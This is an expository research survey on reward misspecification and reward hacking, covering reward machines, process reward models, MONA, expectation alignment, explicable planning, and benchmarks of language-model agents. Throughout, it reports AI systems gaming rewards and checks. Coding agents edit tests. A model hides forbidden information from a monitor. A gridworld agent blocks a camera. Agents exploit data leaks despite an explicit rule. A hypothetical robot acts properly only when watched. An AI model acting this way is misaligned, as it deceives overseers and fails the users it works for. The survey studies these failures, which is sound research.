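Reward machines can express sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. More precisely, they can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can. They can't count without limit, so no reward machine can check that a robot has returned exactly as many books as it has borrowed if it can borrow any number. This hardly matters for everyday scripts, because they are short.

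A bigger worry is how events are chosen and detected. A separate function detects events from the agent's situation, and the machine relies on its output. The machine therefore enforces the order of the detected events, such as standing at the desk, which may differ from the events that people care about, such as registering the loan. Somebody also has to choose the events and their order. Another approach derives the acceptable orders from a collection of stories, using a structure called a trajectory tree.

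Splitting a task into rewarded stages can also make the whole plan worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a version in which the agent learns a separate policy for each arrow of the diagram, with a bonus for completing it as soon as possible. In the office, this agent goes to the nearest coffee station even when another would make the whole trip shorter, because the policy for getting coffee is learned without regard to the walk that follows.

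### Rewarding steps of reasoning

When a language model writes out a solution, the state is usually the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, so a reward can depend on the order of the steps without a separate machine to track it. The difficulty is judging whether each step is good.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the typical reward as zero for every intermediate step and a single score at the end, for example for a correct final answer. This works like the delivery-only reward, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess receive the same score.

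The alternative is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. According to the survey, Lightman and colleagues trained one at scale by having people label individual steps, which produced the PRM800K dataset. Human labels are expensive, so others have estimated them automatically. In one method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is how often the final answer is correct. The survey cites a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which found that these estimates were often worse than human labels.

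These automatic labels also make the reward depend on the outcome again. They score a step by how often it leads to the right answer, so an unsupported leap or a trick that a human reader would reject still gets a high score if it works. In the library, wedging the side door open on the way in would score well because it often leads to a quick delivery.

Human or learned judges of the steps can also be fooled, and scoring every step gives the model more judgments to exploit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) collects findings that training on human feedback can increase people's approval of incorrect answers, that coding agents modify the tests that score them when this earns reward, and that reinforcement learning can exploit learned verifiers.

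Summing the step scores creates a loop very like the one at the loan desk. Suppose a solution has four steps, which a process reward model scores at 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9. Adding five harmless restatements of the problem at 0.9 each raises the total to 7.4, although the bad step is still there. Averaging is better but still rewards the padding, since the average rises from about 0.73 to 0.82.

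A proposed fix is to score the whole chain by its weakest step. The solution above then scores 0.2 with or without the padding, and only changing the weak step can raise the score. This suits mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the argument.

The rule suits scripts less well. The model can raise the minimum score by improving the weak step, but it can also delete that step, which leaves a minimum of 0.9. Unless the judge notices the gap and marks down the next step, the rule penalizes a badly done step more than a missing one. Someone who complains that the robot skips the loan desk would want the missing step penalized more.

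### Approving steps before their results are known

All of these methods still let a later payoff reinforce an earlier step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a method that doesn't, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high return through several steps that would not have worked individually.

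A MONA agent doesn't maximize the return. In state s, it chooses the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

Suppose the robot can wedge the library's side door open on its way in, and walk out through it later without passing the guard. Under ordinary training, the early delivery also reinforces the wedging. Under MONA, the only reward for wedging the door is the overseer's approval of that step, and an overseer who sees no point in it gives none. The overseer doesn't have to work out the robot's plan. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan compared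 such early steps to investments. An agent has no reason to make them if they earn little at the time and the overseer sees little value in them.

MONA therefore pulls an agent towards the expected plan almost by construction, because a step is rewarded only if it looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval as a kind of reward shaping, but the cancellation in the shaping theorem doesn't apply. If registering the loan has a potential of 3, an ordinary agent takes into account that it will lose the 3 when it leaves. A MONA agent ignores that later loss, so the bonus can affect its choice at the desk.

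In the main experiment with language models, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases from a description of a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

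Both versions received the same rewards for the same steps, and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could reinforce how the model had written those tests. Rewarding the intermediate step was therefore not enough to prevent the hack, since ordinary training also rewarded it. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They suspect that this affected what the model explored.

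A second experiment, on loan applications, had a similar result. Ordinary training taught a model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next while hiding it from a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

The third, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers intended it to push in one box; the camera would then detect the box and the episode would end. An agent that planned far enough ahead instead used one box to block the camera's view and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

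MONA works only if the approval is independent of the results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the current step. The agent learned to steer the frozen copy, and the multi-step hack came back. Automatic labels for reasoning steps also come from playing the task out, which counts against combining them with MONA.

MONA also doesn't help with a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer. In the library, walking out with an unregistered book is a single step that immediately earns 10, so the overseer must notice it and penalize it heavily. The choice of step size therefore matters a great deal. If "fetch the book" counts as one action, the overseer approves the whole errand at once, and every shortcut fits within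 that one step. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### What this costs in performance

Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will almost by definition earn less reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximize the total. How much that matters depends on the reward. In the programming task, the lost reward came from passing weak tests, and the code improved. In Go, where the reward for winning is exactly right, earning less of it would mean playing worse. They think MONA would have struggled to find AlphaGo's move 37, since human experts didn't see the point of it at the time. Similarly, an overseer who has never thought of checking the returns trolley might not approve of a robot heading for it.

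In the grid experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could optimize. With accurate approval, one step was enough for the intended behavior. As they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. That horizon is easy to find in a grid because the researchers can recognize the hack. Someone using MONA against hacks that nobody can detect would have to choose the horizon without that help.

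*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with a learned model as the overseer. In data released by the original team, a neural-network agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as the reward. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs.

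The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is not a reliable measure of how much performance is lost with a realistic overseer, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task also has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might restore performance or bring back the hacking.

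## Why do people misjudge what a reward will produce?

Someone who writes a reward also has to guess how the agent will respond to it. Suppose the person sending the robot to the library believes that the exit gate stays locked until staff record the loan. They offer 10 for delivery, with a penalty of 1 per step. This would be a good reward if the gate worked, because the only way out with the book would lead past the loan desk. But the gate broke last week, and the robot walks straight out. The person still cares about the loan record, but left it out of the reward because they thought the library would enforce it.

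In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) base their definition of reward misspecification on mistakes like this one. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they don't use a true reward. They start from the behavior a person expects and treat the written reward as that person's attempt to produce it.

### From expectations to a reward

The framework uses two models of the task. The agent's model contains the states, the available actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, the discount rate and the starting state. The person's model contains the person's beliefs about these things. In the library example, the two models differ only in what happens when the robot reaches the gate without a loan record.

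An expectation has three parts: a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number. Together they limit the policy's occupancy frequency in those states, meaning how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted. At a discount rate of 0.9, a robot that spends one step at the loan desk, three steps after setting out, has an occupancy frequency there of 0.9³ = 0.729. The person in the example has at least two expectations:

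- The occupancy frequency of the loan desk is greater than 0, so the robot goes there at some point.
- The occupancy frequency of another reader's table is equal to 0, so the robot never goes there.

Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that people don't think in occupancy frequencies. They chose this measure because it can express both goals and places to avoid, and because a policy's return depends only on the rewards and on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expressing expectations about the order of events requires states that record what has already happened, as the states of a reward machine do.

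The person then guesses which policies the agent might choose under a given reward. The reward is human-sufficient if, in the person's own model, all of these policies would meet every expectation. It is misspecified if, in the agent's model, at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation.

The delivery reward passes the first test because the best route goes through the desk when the gate works. It fails the second because the shortcut returns 7 when the gate is broken, while the expected route returns only 5. Under the definition, a tie also makes the reward misspecified. Without the step penalty, both routes return 10, so the reward is misspecified even if the robot happens to register every loan.

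The person may also guess wrong because they know the gate is broken but doubt that the robot will work out what this allows. Or they may understand both the library and the robot but overlook a path, such as the side door.

A reward is often much shorter than a list of expectations given to the agent in its place. The list would also have gaps, because people don't mention things they consider impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

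### Two switches

In the main example, an agent can use one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. A supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state, but thinks switch A leads there when it is really switch B. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor must favor A, so the agent will end up in the unsafe state. A reward that favors B would produce the outcome the supervisor wants, but the supervisor would reject it as dangerous.

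This proves the paper's first theorem, that for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In such cases, it makes no sense to look for the person's one true reward and hand it to the agent. The expectations still carry over, since "reach the safe state" means the same thing in both models.

In this example, the designer can only reward pressing a switch, because the reward depends on the current state and action, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arriving in the safe state, one reward would work in both models. The agent would press B, and the supervisor would be surprised by the choice but satisfied with the result. Rewarding outcomes is therefore safer than rewarding actions when people are unsure how actions work.

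Rewarding outcomes doesn't always help, though. Suppose a robot has to inspect a red room and a blue room, and its reward at each step depends only on which room it is in. The designer believes that the robot starts in the red room and that a one-way door leads from there to the blue one. To make the robot move on, the blue room must have the higher reward. But if the robot actually starts in the blue room and the door leads to the red one, the red room must have the higher reward. No pair of rewards works for both layouts, so the designer would need to track which rooms the robot has visited and reward the first visit to each.

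The broken gate is a milder case. A one-time bonus of 3 for registering the loan is human-sufficient and also produces the expected route when the gate is broken. The person could have written this reward but saw no reason to. Many everyday gaps are probably like this.

### Asking before acting

An agent that knows its reward may be incomplete could try to work out what the person expected, but it can't reliably read this directly from the reward. People leave out what they think is inevitable, and they also reward steps that are only means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes the second problem in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from human judgments. If people judge a state by its prospects, the algorithm may treat reaching a promising state as a goal in itself. The paper proves that, in a constructed example, even slight confusion between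 means and ends leads to severe misalignment.

Mechergui and Sreedharan instead use the reward to work out what the person must have pictured. Their algorithm assumes that the agent knows the person's model, and that the person expects an optimal policy. It handles only two kinds of expectation, states to visit and states to avoid, and it has four steps:

1. Find the policies that are optimal in the person's model under the written reward.
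2. Treat every state that all of them visit as possibly required, and every state that none of them visits as possibly forbidden.
3. Look for a policy in the agent's own model that visits all the possibly required states and avoids all the possibly forbidden ones.
4. If no such policy exists, ask the person about a state that causes a conflict, update the lists and try again.

The two lists may contain extra items, but they include every real expectation, because the person would not have accepted a reward whose optimal policies violated one. A policy that satisfies both lists therefore meets every expectation.

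The algorithm rules out better methods along with harmful shortcuts. In the library, every optimal policy in the person's model passes the loan desk, so the robot goes there without asking. None of these policies passes the table where another reader is sitting, so the robot stays away from it. None passes the returns trolley either, so the robot will avoid the trolley and go upstairs, even if a copy of the book is on the trolley. It won't ask first, because it asks only when it can't satisfy all its guesses at once.

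Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of small grid world, with four grid sizes and five random versions of each. It used between 1.4 and 14.25 queries on average, depending on the grid. The highest average came from a grid of 121 squares, so the queries covered only a small fraction of the states. Even the slowest set of problems took less than four minutes on average. An older query-based method failed to solve any problem within 30 minutes.

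They also compared the new algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The simplified method's policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new algorithm's broke none. This comparison is a little unfair, because the simplified method could not ask questions. The results also provide little evidence about real users, because a program answered all the questions from a list of the true expectations, and the algorithm received the person's model in advance, which is probably the hardest thing to obtain in practice.

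Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax that last assumption by starting from a set of models the person might hold. They focus on bottlenecks, states that every path to the goal must pass through, because people have no reason to mention a step they think is unavoidable. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city center. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, but the agent does, and it plans a route that misses both.

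Their method collects the bottlenecks from all possible models and asks as few questions as it can. On grids of 64 squares, it needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a method that asked about every candidate. In a fourth environment of connected rooms, the simpler method also needed only 3.2. These were simulations too, and Tulli and colleagues name user studies as the next step.

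### Measuring the gap

Researchers in explicable planning study how to produce plans that match what an observer expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, measured this by having people watch a plan and mark each action as expected or not. The plan's score was the share of actions they marked as expected.

Asking people about every plan is slow, so Kulkarni and colleagues predicted these scores from three measures of the distance between the agent's plan and an expected one. Action distance compares the sets of distinct actions in the two plans. Causal link distance compares how one action makes the next possible. State sequence distance compares the situation after each step and counts any extra steps in the longer plan as completely different.

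Action distance isn't enough because it ignores the order of actions. In a lane change, drivers expect a car to turn on its indicator and then move across. A car that moves across and then turns on its indicator has performed the same actions, so the action distance is 0. If the state records only the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans' states differ completely after each of the first three actions and match after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 0.75.

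People usually accept more than one plan. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a plan's inexplicability as its distance from the nearest expected plan. That distance can be the difference in cost between the plan and the lowest-cost plan in the observer's model, with both costs calculated in that model.

The fourth measure is Bayesian. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) assume that the observer has one or more models of the agent in mind but suspects that none of them is right. They represent this suspicion as an "unknown model" under which every behavior is equally likely. A plan is explicable to the extent that the observer still believes one of the familiar models after seeing it.

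Suppose an observer at the library knows that the gate is broken. In the observer's model of the robot, each step carries a penalty of 1, and leaving with an unregistered book adds a penalty of 5. The expected route then has a total penalty of 5, and the shortcut has a total of 3 + 5 = 8.

| Measure | Expected route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions marked as expected | 1 | 0.67 if the observer objects to leaving, otherwise 1 |
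| Action distance from the expected plan | 0 | 0.4 |
| Extra cost in the observer's model | 0 | 3 |
| Probability that the observer's model is right | 0.94 | 0.46 |

For the last row, assume that these are the only two routes and that the likelihood of a route in the observer's model is proportional to e^(−cost). The shortcut then has a likelihood of about 0.047 in that model and 0.5 in the unknown model. If the observer gave the unknown model a probability of 0.1 beforehand, the probability of the familiar model after seeing the shortcut is

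(0.9 × 0.047) / (0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Unlike the extra cost, this probability also depends on what else the robot could have done. If the library had ten equally low-cost ways to register a loan, the probability would fall to 0.33, because the robot would have passed over more good options.

The measure in the first row of the table can miss skipped steps. Observers score only the actions the robot takes, so a missing step lowers the score only if they rate a later action lower because of it. Entering a library, finding a book and leaving are all normal actions, so an observer who doesn't notice that the robot never checked the book out would give the shortcut a perfect score.

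All four measures quantify surprise and don't directly measure harm, so a robot that drives through the stacks in reverse may score as badly as one that takes the book from another reader.

### Changing the plan or explaining it

An agent whose optimal plan would surprise people can choose a more expected plan instead. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers scored training plans and answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. The researchers used the scores and answers to build a model of what drivers expect, and the planner then searched for plans with a high predicted score. On all 13 new problems, ten people rated these plans as more expected than the optimal plans. On seven of the problems, choosing the more expected plan meant accepting a less efficient one.

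Meeting people's expectations led to suboptimal plans more consistently for a robot delivering drinks and electronic devices. The optimal plan was to carry a cup and a device on the same tray, but people expected separate trips because the drink might spill. Every plan that met this expectation scored worse on the robot's objective. The observers knew about a risk that this objective left out, so the extra trips were not just for appearances.

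Alternatively, the robot can keep its plan and correct the person's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. The robot tells the person about differences between their models until its plan is also the best one in the person's updated model. They tested this in a mock search-and-rescue task, in which a robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander follows its progress on an outdated map.

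In the first study, 22 participants took the robot's role and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Most participants who weren't told to be brief marked every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest set of changes that made the route the best. Participants generally agreed that such updates were necessary but were less sure that the updates were sufficient, and many added written comments.

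In the second study, 27 participants acted as the commander in a game with 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the participant decided whether it was the best possible or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation, which came in the form of changes to the map. A large majority of the participants who requested explanations judged the routes correctly.

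This result is encouraging but not conclusive. After a full explanation, the correct answer was always that the route was the best possible, so someone who just trusted the robot would also have done well. Participants also mostly judged correctly on maps where a partial explanation showed only that the route would work, which is better evidence.

On average in the study, the robot's own best plan cost 5.5 and needed an explanation with 2.5 map changes. Plans that were already the best on the commander's map cost 16 and needed no explanation, and compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one change. Matching expectations therefore almost tripled the plan's cost, yet in practice participants still requested an explanation about a third of the time.

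Explanation works best when the gap comes from a false belief. If the robot explains that the gate is broken, the person will understand why it skipped the desk, but they will still want the loan recorded. The explanation may help them write a better reward for the next errand, but only a different plan would have helped with this one.

Designers can sometimes change the environment instead. Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) describe a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, which it can't do. Building barriers there would lead customers to expect the longer route that the robot takes. The barriers only need to be built once, whereas a robot that changes its plans to suit observers loses some efficiency every time. In the library, repairing the gate would make the expected route the best one again.

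### Problems with following expectations

All of these methods need to know what people expect. Kulkarni and colleagues built their model of what drivers expect from majority answers and left out two questions on which opinion was divided. One asked whether a car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the center of its lane. Nine drivers said yes and 11 said no, so the car will surprise about half of them whatever it does. For the delivery robot, an expert wrote the model of people's expectations, so it reflects one person's view of them.

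Expectations also change as people watch. In the calculation above, one shortcut reduces the observer's confidence in the familiar model from 0.9 to 0.46, and a second would reduce it to about 0.07. A third would hardly be a surprise. The planning method in the 2020 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues assumes that observers become more likely to ignore odd behavior as it is repeated. This makes sense for a robot that takes an odd route around a restaurant, but people can also get used to a robot that never records its loans, even though the library keeps losing track of its books.

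Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied how people's expectations change. Their 60 online participants followed the schedule of a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Guests who were farther away paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules, one pickup at a time, and reported after each pickup what they thought the traffic was like.

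| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score | What participants concluded about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed views |
| Most expected at the start | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light, which was wrong |
| Planned around changing beliefs | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy, which was right |

The most expected schedule lost money because it sent the taxi to all four distant guests, which also reinforced participants' mistaken belief that the roads were clear. The third schedule collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones, which let participants work out that traffic was heavy and make sense of the nearby pickups. Its payoff was about a fifth below the best. With only 20 people per schedule and a single scenario, the study can't show how often expected plans turn out this badly, but it does show that a plan can score high on explicability and still be poor and leave the observer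 misinformed.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent can use a model of what people believe to deceive them as well as to help them. For example, a robot could make its observed behavior perfectly explicable by visiting the loan desk only when somebody is watching.

A robot can also get a low inexplicability score by doing very little. For example, a robot locked in a cage behaves exactly as everyone expects, as Kulkarni and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper.

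### How well people predict automated systems

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often behave in ways that seem to defy their rewards, and that existing tools explain single actions, single runs or whole policies. It proposes a way to ask about a pattern of behavior. The user defines a function that assigns a number to any policy, such as the share of errands on which the robot leaves without a loan record, and then asks why that number is high. The paper suggests how to adapt three existing explanation methods to such questions but doesn't implement the adaptations.

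Another approach is to teach people the policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes systems that show people gradually harder demonstrations, test them along the way, and give more demonstrations when they answer incorrectly. This requires a finished policy, so it can correct people's expectations but comes too late to help them choose the reward.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and guessing where else it would succeed. The guesses followed consistent patterns. But when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' strengths did not match those patterns. The study tested whether answers were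 correct, not which steps an agent takes, and its models are now old. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people's predictions improve as models do.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, using algorithms that rank social media posts. Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how it worked. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

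The researchers expected people to succeed only when an algorithm met three conditions. Its underlying idea had to come easily to mind, form a single concept, and mean the same thing to the person as to the algorithm. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three and 54% for the rest. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict how a large language model would rank posts by writing quality, but did little better than chance when the algorithm favored posts with a high proportion of commas.

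Ranking posts is much simpler than carrying out a plan, so the percentages may not apply to agents. If the three conditions carry over, a short reward can still produce behavior that people find hard to predict. With a bonus of 3 for registering the loan, the library robot goes to the desk on quiet days and skips it on busy ones, so the simple predictions that it follows the rules or that it takes shortcuts are each wrong some of the time.

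Popowski and colleagues also found that 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly despite having little or no idea of the real rule. For example, someone who thought an algorithm ranked posts by views could do well when it really ranked them by likes, because popular posts tend to have plenty of both. Similarly, someone who thinks the library robot cares about loan records will predict its route correctly on every errand until the gate breaks, and will have no reason to doubt that belief before then.

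## What unexpected routes have trained agents taken?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress or for finishing. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of the race, so they expected the agent to complete the course quickly. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

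Krakovna and colleagues treat the points the boat earned for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the reward-optimal plan. The boat had the same incentive as a library robot that returns a book and then registers it again for another bonus.

The Lego arm earned its reward without a loop by flipping a red block instead of stacking it on a blue one, because the reward measured only the height of the red block's bottom face. Most people would never think to specify that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, or that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description of the goal would include both requirements.

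In another of their cases, a simulated robot hand that learned from human evaluators hovered between the camera and the object, which fooled an evaluator into thinking it had grasped the object. In a third, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 such cases. An earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the collection to behavior that is clearly a hack and leaves out plans that are merely poor. A collection like this shows that agents find many kinds of loophole, but it can't show how often they do so, because people report the striking cases. Recent studies of language-model agents measure rates, though they count quite different things.

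### The boat race as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test worlds from 2017, into text that a language model can read. In five of them, the observed reward, which training would use, differs from the hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In the other four, the two rewards are the same, and the agent must cope with hazards or changed conditions.

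Four models tried each world without training on it, in 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average scores for two of the models.

| World | Intended route | Tempting alternative | GPT-5-mini: observed, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Go the long way around a penalized tile | Cut across the tile, which costs nothing if no supervisor is present | 28.1, 13.4 | 25.8, 12.3 |
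| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Step on and off one rewarded arrow | 9.4, 12.7 | 24.1, 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | 13.3, 3.4 | 7.8, 3.8 |
| Sokoban | Push a box only in ways the agent can undo | Push it where it will get stuck | 41.2, 34.8 | 32.3, 22.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Carry on as normal and accept being shut down | Avoid or disable the off-switch | −33.4, −17.8 | −1.6, 41.3 |

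In Boat Race, a small version of CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini started looping between two squares after about 36 steps. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track.

In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the long route when the supervisor was present, so this looks more like a preference for short paths.

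High hidden scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the interruption square, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. It walked onto the square, as the designers wanted, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

The prompts contained the grid, the available actions and the character representing the agent, but not the goal or the reward. A model that doesn't know the goal can score badly without gaming anything. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without the hint. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the gap. Still, the hint closed more than half of the difference between the two models' scores, so the missing goal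 mattered a lot for this model.

### What further training did in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. In their method, a model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned more total reward than the rest of the group. Training used only the observed reward. Before this training, all four models did badly in every world, and the gap between the two scores had not yet appeared.

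In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward ended near 0. Çağatan and Zhao call lap completion the best policy and report that the models never tried it during training. They estimate the highest possible observed reward at about 50, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only 24.1 for nearly perfect laps. By that figure, stepping back and forth earns almost as much observed reward as completing laps, much like the two library routes that both return 10. Even a model that had completed a full lap by chance would have gained little observed reward by switching to it.

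The results in Absent Supervisor were more mixed. The two smallest models learned to collect observed reward while their hidden reward stayed near 0. Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed reward and 10 hidden reward, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Training opened a gap of roughly 15 points in these larger models, but it also raised their hidden reward. The largest model's runs in these two worlds stopped before converging, so the final gap could be different.

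In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses 1 point for each step. The reward is correct, but most of the models, those with up to 7 billion parameters, learned to walk into the water. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and an agent that drowned early lost fewer points than one that wandered until time ran out. The training method compares attempts only with one another, so when none reached the goal, it reinforced drowning quickly. One run of the largest model, however, learned to reach the goal.

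Training worked well in the Distributional Shift environment, where the agent must handle a changed layout and the observed reward matches the intended one.

Several standard remedies failed:

- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help it notice the loop.
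- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the shortcuts, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

These failures fit the earlier point that training can reinforce only what an agent tries. A language model starts out fairly competent, so it finds an easy source of reward almost at once and stops looking for others. These models were small, came from one family and trained on tiny grids, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about today's leading agents.

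### Shortcuts in data analysis

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents more realistic work. Each agent had to write a program that predicts one column of a table from the others. It could score the program on a public test set as often as it liked, and it had to get the best score it could. The researchers also scored the final program on data that the agent never saw.

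Each of the three kinds of task contained a shortcut that worked only on the public test. In one, the rows came in groups, for instance several readings from the same device, and the value to predict was

y = signal from the features + offset for the device + noise

The signal accounted for about 40% of the variance, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. The features carry no information about the offset, so a program that uses only the features leaves at least 60% of the variance unexplained. But every device in the public test also had four rows in the training data. A program that averages those four values captures the offset too, which leaves about 25% unexplained. The noise accounts for 20% of that, and the other 5% comes from averaging only four values. The held-out data contained new devices, so this method didn't work there.

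Another task had near-copies of each test row in the training data, and the agent could copy their values. In the last task, the labels were coin flips, so the right response was to report that there was nothing to find.

Two language models judged whether each final program was a case of reward hacking, and on average they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the device task, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. In half of the runs, the prompt included a validity rule, under which a better score doesn't count if it depends on leaked data, duplicates, overlapping groups or similar shortcuts.

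| Agent | Hacking rate without the rule | Hacking rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule reduced hacking by 6.2 percentage points overall, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction. The increase for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be due to chance. Kimi K2.5's overall hacking rate is misleadingly low because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

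The rate without the rule is hard to interpret. Agents were told to get the lowest error on the public test, but not that the program would have to work for new devices. An analyst might reasonably use a device's past readings to predict its next one. The judges were also instructed to count ordinary optimization as reward hacking if the result failed on the held-out data. The 54.0% rate is stronger evidence that agents disregarded what the user wanted, because the prompt in those runs ruled out overlapping groups and duplicates.

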